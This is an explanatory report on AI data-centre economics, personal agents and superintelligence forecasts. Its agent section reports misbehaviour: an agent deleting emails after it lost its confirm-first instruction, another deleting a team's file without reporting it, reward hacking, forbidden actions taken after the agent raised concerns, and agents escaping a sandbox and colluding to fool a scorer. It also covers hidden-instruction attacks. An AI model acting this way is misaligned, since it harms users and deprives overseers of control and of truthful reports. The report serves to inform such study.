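Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, began as a conventional data centre. Builders started clearing the land in April 2022, and two years ago the site was still handling web traffic, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). Meta then reworked it for AI. It now consists of ordinary data centre buildings, space in other companies' data centres and rows of weatherproof tents, all connected by miles of fibre so that they can work as one machine.

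Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) estimates the data centre's growth from satellite images, regulatory filings and the size of its cooling equipment. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022.

| Date | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Capital cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 76 megawatts | 87,000 | $2.9 billion |
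| January 2026 | 368 megawatts | 419,000 | $13.9 billion |
| August 2026 | 471 megawatts | 536,000 | $17.8 billion |
| November 2026 | 676 megawatts | 770,000 | $25.6 billion |
| July 2028 (projected) | 1,022 megawatts | 1,164,000 | $38.7 billion |

Meta trained its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, on the first phase of Prometheus. A single model accounts for only a small share of the site's cost. The site as it stood in January 2026 cost $13.9 billion. If Muse Wonder had occupied all of it for three months, and everything in it lasted six years, the model's share would be about $580 million before electricity and salaries. Meta hasn't published how many chips it used for the training or how long the training took.

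Running so many chips together is hard because a fault in one machine can slow or stop the entire job. Lee and colleagues report one interruption for roughly every 47,000 hours of chip time during Muse Wonder's training. At that rate, a job using 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. Goodput is the share of a job's potential that goes into useful work. Meta still kept it above 85% in pre-training and 90% in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores.

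Lee and colleagues expect Prometheus to reach about a million chips. Epoch AI projects 1,164,000 H100-equivalents at the site in 2028, which would be only about half a million of the newer chips, since each does more than twice the work of an H100. Either Meta plans to keep building after 2028, or Epoch AI has underestimated the site.

### Hyperion and the other large sites

Meta's next site, Hyperion in Louisiana, is much larger and isn't running yet. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July that Meta had raised the baseline infrastructure budget from $10 billion to $50 billion (*Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). The whole campus is due to be completed in 2036, according to 李 (*Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*).

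Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) puts Hyperion's cost at $78.2 billion by the end of 2029, when the data centre would have only about two gigawatts for its computing equipment. Gerke's *Hyperion-Campus* puts the final cost above $250 billion. Meta's figure of $50 billion is probably lower because it covers buildings and infrastructure but not most of the chips. Five gigawatts of computing equipment would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt.

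A gigawatt costs roughly $38 billion at both sites, but it should provide more than twice as much computing at Hyperion because the chips will be newer. A company that waits for newer chips gets more computing per dollar, but has less computing to compete with in the meantime.

The table lists the five sites with the most power for computing equipment, as Epoch AI estimates it.

| Site | Owner | Megawatts | H100-equivalents |
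|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Anthropic's site at New Carlisle has a quarter more power than OpenAI's at Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon fills it with its own chips, which do less computing per watt. In July, SiliconANGLE (2025) gave the planned size of Abilene, the first Stargate campus, as 1.2 gigawatts, with a reported $40 billion of Nvidia chips. A single site also provides only part of the computing a company can use. SpaceXAI owns the largest data centre in the world, but its Grok models are not among the top three.

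### Training, experiments and inference

A laboratory uses its chips for training, research experiments and inference. The final training of a large model occupies tens of thousands of closely connected chips, or more, for weeks or months. Most experiments are much smaller, but laboratories run a great many of them because researchers have to test ideas before risking a full run. An inference request needs only a small group of chips, so a company can spread inference over many sites.

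Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to inference. Only a minority of the $5 billion was spent on the final training of models OpenAI released, and most of the rest went to experiments.

That was before agents became popular, and inference has since become harder to separate from training and research. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, so much of its training consists of running the model. OpenAI's researchers also now give work to agents, so some inference is part of research.

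In October, Zuckerberg told investors that training is a large fixed cost, so a company with a leading model should sell as much profitable inference as it can, according to Eastmoney's translation. Meta can use the same model, Muse Wonder, to run the personal agent, write software for subscribers to its coding product and answer other companies' requests. However, chips running the agent can't be used at the same time to test ideas for the next model, so a successful agent leaves fewer chips for research now, although its revenue funds research later.

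### What a billion agents would cost

An agent uses far more inference than a chatbot. At the prices Meta charges developers for Muse Spark, a chatbot exchange that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 costs less than half a cent. An agent booking a hotel might take 30 steps, at each one reading 20,000 tokens of web pages, instructions and its own earlier work and writing 500. That booking would cost about 81 cents, roughly 175 times as much. The true ratio may be lower because software can avoid much of the rereading, but Sentinel, the system that checks Muse's actions, adds to the cost.

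If an active user costs $20 a month in compute, enough for about 25 such bookings, a billion users would cost $240 billion a year. The $20 is an assumption, not Meta's figure. The total would be nearly all of Meta's revenue, which was running at about $258 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta is building the capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. He also expects Muse to become more than ten times as efficient within one year. A tenfold gain would cut the cost to $24 billion a year, or $2 per user per month.

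Meta could probably afford $24 billion. If businesses paid a 5% fee on purchases made through Muse (another assumption), each user would have to buy $480 worth of goods and travel a year to cover the cost of serving them, or $4,800 worth without the efficiency gain. Spending $480 is plausible for many American households, though perhaps not for most users of Meta's apps.

A tenfold gain in one year would not be unusual. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, thanks to better algorithms, distillation and newer chips. But the cost of completing real errands may not fall as quickly, and companies rarely keep offering the same quality for long. Muse Wonder, the larger model, costs about 50 times as much per test task as Muse Ember, so moving every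 user from Ember to Wonder would more than cancel a tenfold gain.

Lower costs would also encourage people to use their agents more. If each errand became ten times cheaper and people ran five times as many, the bill would fall only by half, to $120 billion. Using a chatbot takes a person's attention, which limits how much they can ask. An agent can check flight prices all night while its user sleeps, so Meta will probably have to ration free use even if every step becomes very cheap.

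### What slows the building

Electricity is the clearest constraint at Prometheus. On August 31, 2026, infrared drone footage showed heat rising from four of six tents beside a gas power plant, and roughly 69% of the plant's capacity was running. A second group of tents looked finished but had no power. Epoch AI expected that group to start by the end of November, and the last six tents to start only when their own power plant is ready in mid-2028. If that cautious estimate is right, those six tents will have stood unused for nearly two years.

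Meta builds its own gas plants because the public grid can't supply enough power quickly. At Hyperion, it has promised to cover the construction costs of ten power facilities that Entergy, the local utility, will build, and to help pay for 2.5 gigawatts of renewable energy and about 240 miles of transmission lines. Consumer groups still worry that household bills will rise. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and a US government laboratory projected between 6.7% and 12% for 2028. The same page cites a Gallup poll from March in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area.

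Morales (2026), in *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*, reports that each tent takes about three months to build. Conventional sites take longer and depend on many suppliers. Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, so lower spending does not always mean lower demand.

Memory chips are scarce too. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. When memory prices rise, some of the growth in capex covers the higher prices, so an 84% increase in spending buys less than 84% more computing.

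Money is now a constraint as well, even for these companies. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying its running costs and capex. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $62.4 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Google (minus $9.1 billion) and Meta (minus $2.1 billion), although Google's figure also reflected a European fine and the cost of building chip systems to sell.

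Meta had $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt at the end of September. Those levels would be comfortable for a company of its size without its lease and contract commitments, which are ten times as large. In October a New Mexico judge also imposed a $25 billion privacy penalty on Meta. The company will appeal, and interest on the penalty would add about $3.75 billion a year. A separate settlement over teenagers' mental health could cost up to $18.6 billion over the next decade.

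### Whether it is a bubble

The argument that AI is a bubble, in which investors pay for growth that never comes, begins with how quickly the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and network equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If all four companies divided their 2026 capex in the same way, and the buildings lasted 20 years on average, depreciation on that one year of spending would be about $92 billion a year, excluding power and staff. By comparison, Anthropic, the AI laboratory whose growth has most impressed investors, earned revenue in the third quarter at a rate of about $68 billion a year.

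Suppliers fund some of the demand for their own data centres. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which pays both of them for computing. When Anthropic grows, their cloud sales rise and their shares in it gain value, which makes it easier to justify more data centres. If investors stopped funding Anthropic, its suppliers would lose a customer for data centres they had already spent heavily to build.

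Falling prices also threaten sellers' revenue. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold in a year, customers have to buy 13 times as much of it for sellers to earn the same amount. So far they have bought much more, and many have moved to better and more expensive models. But a company that needs a chatbot to answer questions about parcels may eventually find a cheaper model good enough, and its spending would then fall.

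Defenders of the spending point to revenue, and they have a strong case. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, but even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year. Its operating loss was $567 million, small for a company growing that fast. Amazon believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Customers are already paying for AI services, unlike those dot-com companies that had little or no revenue.

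Meta's results support its spending less directly. Meta (2026) reported that revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, while costs rose 68%. Nearly $10 billion of those costs came from the settlement over teenagers, and without it operating profit would have risen 11%. AI helped by improving recommendations, which kept people on Instagram and Facebook for longer. That return came from the advertising business and is not evidence that people will pay for personal agents. Meta also has no large cloud business like those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it would find it harder to rent out capacity that Muse did not need. It has begun to build one for companies, partly for this reason.

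The revenue makes it hard to argue that today's data centres are useless. The contracts for the years after 2027 are much riskier, because they make sense only if revenue keeps growing at about its current pace. Anthropic's commitments would be reasonable for a company five times its size, but they would ruin it if it stopped growing. AI could therefore be in wide and profitable use while some of the companies that paid for it go bankrupt, in which case both sides of the dispute would be partly right.

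Many of the telephone companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s failed, and others bought the cable cheaply and used it for years. AI chips would be less useful to later buyers, since most would be out of date within six years, but the buildings and power plants would last. A similar crash in AI might even make personal agents cheaper for a while, as owners who needed income rented out their chips for little more than the cost of electricity. It would also make it much harder to raise money for the next, larger training run.

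## How far personal agents can be trusted to act

Personal agents will justify the spending on data centres only if people let them act. OpenClaw, the first agent that large numbers of people trusted with their own computers, was written by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, and not by any of the companies doing the spending. He gave it away, and it spread in early 2026, months before Meta launched Muse.

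### OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs on its user's computer and takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging app. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it works. A program called the gateway receives each request, adds the chat history and a list of permitted tools, and sends all of it to a language model. The model picks an action, such as running a program or writing new code, and the computer carries it out. According to Foroudian's *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform*, OpenClaw also has a lasting memory and can start scheduled jobs by itself.

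People liked OpenClaw because it could work with almost anything on their computer and they didn't have to wait for a large company to offer the same thing. The software was free, though most users paid for the model. In the United States, enthusiasts bought small computers just to keep it running. In China, hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen in March 2026 for engineers to install it, and some local governments subsidized businesses that used it. Cheap Chinese models kept the running costs down, and cloud companies promoted OpenClaw because every new agent needed computing power. But the Chinese government warned its agencies and state banks against installing it on office computers.

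The best-known failure happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, she wrote in a post that appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

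Yue blamed the size of her inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the emails reached that limit, OpenClaw compressed the earlier part of the session and lost her instruction to ask first. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) calls this kind of fault "instruction amnesia". Yue had tried the same routine for weeks on a test inbox too small to reach the limit, so the problem never appeared. Her rule was only text in the conversation. If her email service had required her to click before it deleted anything, losing that text would have done no harm.

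OpenClaw's add-ons have also been a security problem. These add-ons, called "skills", give an agent new abilities by combining a tool with instructions for using it. *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that anyone with an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, can upload a skill to OpenClaw's public library, and that an agent can add skills to itself. In February the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among the library's 2,857, most of them from one campaign to steal passwords and other data.

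OpenAI hired Steinberger the same month. Fortune (2026) quotes Altman promising that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source, with OpenAI's support. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* reports that keeping it open had always been important to Steinberger, by his own account. The project has continued since he stopped being a full-time independent developer. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0 made it easier to set up and changed its memory and security.

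### Errors on long tasks

If a task has 100 steps, all essential and each independent of the others, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish it only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To finish 90% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

Real agents do better than this because they can correct mistakes. An agent that picks the wrong date for a flight may notice that the price looks odd and go back. If an agent corrects nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it finishes about 90% of the tasks. If it corrects half, it finishes 61%. But it can recover only if the action is reversible. Yue's agent had already deleted the emails when it apologised and promised not to do it again.

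In tests of computer use, agents do much worse on longer tasks. The original OSWorld consists of ordinary desktop tasks that took agents fewer than 30 steps on average. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) put the best agent at 90.2% in August. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take more than 250 steps on average, and about 70% of them would take a person over an hour. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* lists Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.3% of tasks fully completed, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 second, with 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 scores 77.7% with partial credit, so its failed attempts earned about 60% of the available marks.

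If steps were independent, scores of 90.2% over 30 steps and 44.3% over 250 steps would both imply that about 99.7% of steps leave no lasting error. The two scores belong to different agents and the step counts are rough, but long tasks seem to be hard largely because they have more steps. Another weakness, which Snorkel AI found, is that agents lose track of information that changes during a task, so they miss updates or follow outdated plans. What happened to Yue is closer to this than to a simple slip.

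The leaderboard leaves out the GPT-6 and Fable models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but that score probably includes partial credit. OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same measure, which is close to the 62.7% Snorkel AI lists for Sol with partial credit and far above the 27.3% it lists without.

### Shopping and errands

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. Any product or plan that met criteria set in advance counted as a success. Software checked details such as sums and price limits, and an AI judge compared the agent's claims with the web pages it cited. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 42 tasks (55%). The overall pass rate across 23 combinations of agent and model was 32%.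 Even strong agents often lost marks for claims that the cited page did not fully support.

The pass mark was demanding, since one poor component could make an otherwise good answer fail. The agents also produced recommendations, plans and documents, which a user can check before spending anything. But when Huang and colleagues graded the same answers again after 30 days, the average score had dropped from 69% to 61% because the web pages had changed.

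Shoppers also don't say everything they want. In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) built 662 tasks from real Amazon products. Some requirements were in the request, some were in the shopper's profile, and some were in answers that the agent received only if it asked the right question. The best of seven models scored 57.1%, and the models met fewer of the hidden requirements than the visible ones. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight open-weight models in 100 shopping trials each. The models filled the cart exactly right in 30% to 57% of trials, and the one that reached the shopper's goal most often also tended to buy things the shopper hadn't requested.

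These scores are too low for unsupervised shopping, though many of the models are older or smaller than the best now on sale. The newest models have also fallen short at work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

### Hostile instructions

A language model reads its user's request and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from other content. Suppose an agent is sorting an inbox, and one email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward every message from the bank to an outside address. The user sees an ordinary newsletter, but the agent may forward the messages.

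To steal private data through an agent, an attacker needs one that can see the data, read text from strangers and send messages out. Simon Willison, a programmer, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft but also makes the agent much less useful, since an agent that can't read strangers' emails, for example, can't sort an inbox.

*From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) describes attacks on OpenClaw in realistic settings, using planted fake secrets to detect leaks of private data. The attacks exposed serious weaknesses at several stages of OpenClaw's work, and an attack at one stage could carry over into later ones. Memory adds to the danger, because an agent could save a hostile instruction today and follow it next week.

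Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models with hidden instructions and other tricks. In November 2026 contestants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. Attempts against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, succeeded 0.3% of the time. Even at that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also send the same email to a million people, and if it works on one copy of a popular agent, it will probably work on many others.

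Companies need to limit what a hijacked agent can do, as Meta tries to do with Muse's Sentinel, but these limits won't prevent every bad purchase.

### Cheating and exceeding permission

Some agents misbehave even when no one is attacking them. One way is reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task without properly doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this or cross other boundaries in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, across 20 models, cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

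In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. Whoever assigned the job would have seen the free space and assumed nothing was wrong. Small differences between models mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

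The most serious case so far happened in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, Faisal reports. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But its successor, Astra 6.2, made an unauthorised offer in the office test by Barres and colleagues, so a model that has learned to stay off other companies' servers may still act without waiting for a colleague's approval.

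Agents sometimes cheat even when they understand the rules. Britain's AISI counts leaving the permitted scope of a test, or doing something the rules explicitly forbid, as cheating. The Decoder reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out.

In everyday use, agents seem to be overeager more often than they cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, mostly from places where programmers talk. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 6% as reward hacking. About 79% of the complaints described little or no lasting damage, and 3.4% described severe harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't show how often agents misbehave, because people rarely post about an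 agent that did its job.

Agents can also copy bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Rejecting a cheat didn't stop others from copying it, and in one experiment 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Unlike most people's personal agents, these agents shared a task and a record of past attempts. But Zuckerberg wants billions of Muse agents to work together, and Vaid's results are a good reason to restrict what those agents can learn from each other.

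### Asking for permission

Requiring an agent to ask before it acts is a weaker safeguard when it asks often, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. If an agent asks 30 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, its user will see a harmful one about once a month, after approving roughly a thousand good ones, and will probably approve it too. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, but it shows how quickly approving requests could become a habit.

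If an agent asks only about important actions, as Muse is meant to do, each question is easier to notice. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are important, and that can depend on quantity. Deleting one email is trivial but deleting several hundred isn't, so a cap on deletions per hour would have protected Yue better than a question about every email. Spending caps and undo periods similarly protect users even when they aren't paying attention at the critical moment.

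### Services that refuse agents

An agent may have its user's permission to act but not the website's. Resy threatens to delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, and it has good reason to worry. Restaurant tables are scarce and usually free to reserve, so a program can grab the best ones and resell them, or hold five and cancel four at the last minute, and Resy can't easily tell an honest agent from a reseller's program.

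Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users, accusing Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permissions as the person it works for. This is persuasive for a single purchase, since people don't generally object when a human assistant shops for an employer, but less so when software can check a page thousands of times an hour. Websites should at least be able to tell that a visitor is an agent and whom it represents, so that a restaurant's booking site, for example, can limit each person to one table.

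Having agents identify themselves won't settle the commercial dispute, because American shops, like the Chinese apps that blocked ByteDance's phone assistant, have advertising income to protect. Amazon itself offers a feature that buys from other companies' websites, so it evidently doesn't object to agents in general.

### Loyalty and dependence

OpenClaw carries no adverts and takes no commission, so it has fewer reasons than Muse to favour a particular shop. But unless the user runs a model at home, its gateway sends messages and file contents to whichever company supplies the model. For now, users have to choose between OpenClaw, which has weaker security, and an agent that protects them better against thieves but is run by a company with more to gain from steering its customers.

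Commissions could do harm that no single user would notice. Suppose an agent steered one purchase in ten towards an option that cost 10% more. At an average price of $200, about what Meta reports for Muse, the user would lose an average of $2 per purchase. Nobody could detect that from their own receipts, but an auditor with records of a million purchases easily could. Independent audits would therefore protect people better than advice to shop carefully. Adverts need the same kind of check, as the experiment with sponsored flights showed.

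Users can also become attached to an AI. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some people said it felt like losing a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. In a four-week trial with about 1,000 people that year, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse.

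Users may also come to depend on a personal agent for practical reasons. After a few years it may hold details of their doctors, passwords, relatives and tastes, and moving this information to a competitor could be so tedious that people put up with higher prices or worse advice. The company could also close, or it could delete the records, as Manus did with some customers' records after its split from Meta. A right to export an agent's memory in a form that other agents can read would greatly reduce this practical dependence, though not users' affection for a particular agent.

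### What greater intelligence would fix

Better models will probably fix most ordinary errors. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3%. If steps are independent, the rate of uncorrected errors only had to halve to produce that gain, from about one in 160 steps to one in 310. Halving it twice more would raise completion to about 82%. A more capable agent would also ask better questions about what its user wants, but it would still have to ask, because the data doesn't include all of the user's preferences.

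Intelligence helps less against hostile instructions, because attackers get better AI too. In a Gray Swan (2025) contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attacks on agents succeeded, or 3.4%, compared with 2.8% in a November 2026 contest. The contests used different models and targets, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest the problem will soon disappear. An agent also has to follow some instructions from strangers, such as a school's request to return a form by Friday. Choosing the right ones depends on what the user has authorised as well as on how intelligent the agent is.

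Whether an agent cheats depends heavily on how its developer trained it. The large drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's test suggests that developers can train some of this behaviour away. Without such training, greater intelligence would make cheating more dangerous. AISI warns, according to The Decoder, that more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if they cheat no more often. Better agents could ease approval fatigue or worsen it, because they need to ask less often, but their users will also be less alert on the rare occasions when the agents are wrong.

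More intelligent agents would still have conflicts of interest. An agent that earns more from one hotel than another would only get better at arguing for that hotel. Agents would also still need permission to use services such as Resy. Contracts, laws and independent audits have to deal with these problems. Emotional dependence would probably grow as agents improved, since people have less reason to leave an assistant that understands them well.

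## Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive

Published forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people call "timelines", including the first AI with a given ability, its first effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

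The most discussed recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group, and estimates when AI will reach two milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the first, a superhuman AI researcher, as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. The second, top-expert-dominating AI, beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it is superintelligence in the usual sense.

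Company leaders talk more about AGI than about superintelligence. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI two to three years away in October, and by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", which can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. He most recently gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) cites a January 2025 report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. Suleyman told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would automate most white-collar computer work within 12 to 18 months.

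The table also includes two independent forecasters, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gave his odds in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). The last two rows come from a 2023 survey by the group AI Impacts of 2,778 AI researchers.

| Who | Stated | Milestone | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | August 2026 | Superintelligence | "In the next few years" | None |
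| Zuckerberg | 2026 | Billions of personal agents | Within five years | None |
| Altman and Pachocki | June 2026 | AI doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | March 2028 | "May" |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI that surpasses human intelligence | By 2027 | "Could" |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028–2029 | None |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |
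| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI that automates most white-collar computer work | By August 2027 | None |
| Wu, Alibaba | September 2025 | Superintelligence that improves itself | None | None |
| Liang, DeepSeek | July 2024 | AGI | Two, five or ten years | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Over 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
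| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |
| Surveyed researchers | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 50% |
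| Surveyed researchers | 2023 | Machines that can fully automate every occupation | 2116 | 50% |

Only two rows give a numerical probability that AI will beat the best human experts by a stated date. Lifland and colleagues say 35–65% before 2028, and Erdil says about 20% before 2029, so they disagree. Many of the other forecasts could all come true. Legg could be right about 2027 and Erdil about 2040, because an AI that thinks as well as an ordinary person may still be unable to do many jobs.

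Small differences in a question's wording can change forecasts by decades. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, but the surveyed researchers' median dates for these two milestones were 69 years apart. At least one of those medians therefore doesn't accurately reflect what the researchers believed.

### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

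In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, saw a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all the update's contributors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

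The main reason was a METR study, in which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is roughly the result if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 = 1.74).

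They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit from each gain in general capability | July or December 2027 |
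| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The group runs the full model, which simulates recursive self-improvement, many times with different assumptions. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of runs had AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The group used only those runs for its February 2027 estimate. When it also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the estimate moved later.

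The first four methods extend a trend and leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is some evidence for those dates. But several rely on the same company's data. Discarding runs is also risky when so few remain, because it gives a good answer only if the 1.7 is about right. An uncertain measurement that conflicts this strongly with earlier expectations should normally move a forecast only part of the way towards it. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had been so wrong but found no firm answer.

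The result depends most on the assumption that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when the team included other laboratories' models. AI would have sped up progress about 1.3-fold if it were responsible for 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, or 1.4-fold if it were responsible for half of a doubling. With either figure, there would be much less reason for the November forecast to differ from the August one.

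Outsiders can't easily settle this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also warns that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

### What a doubling would require

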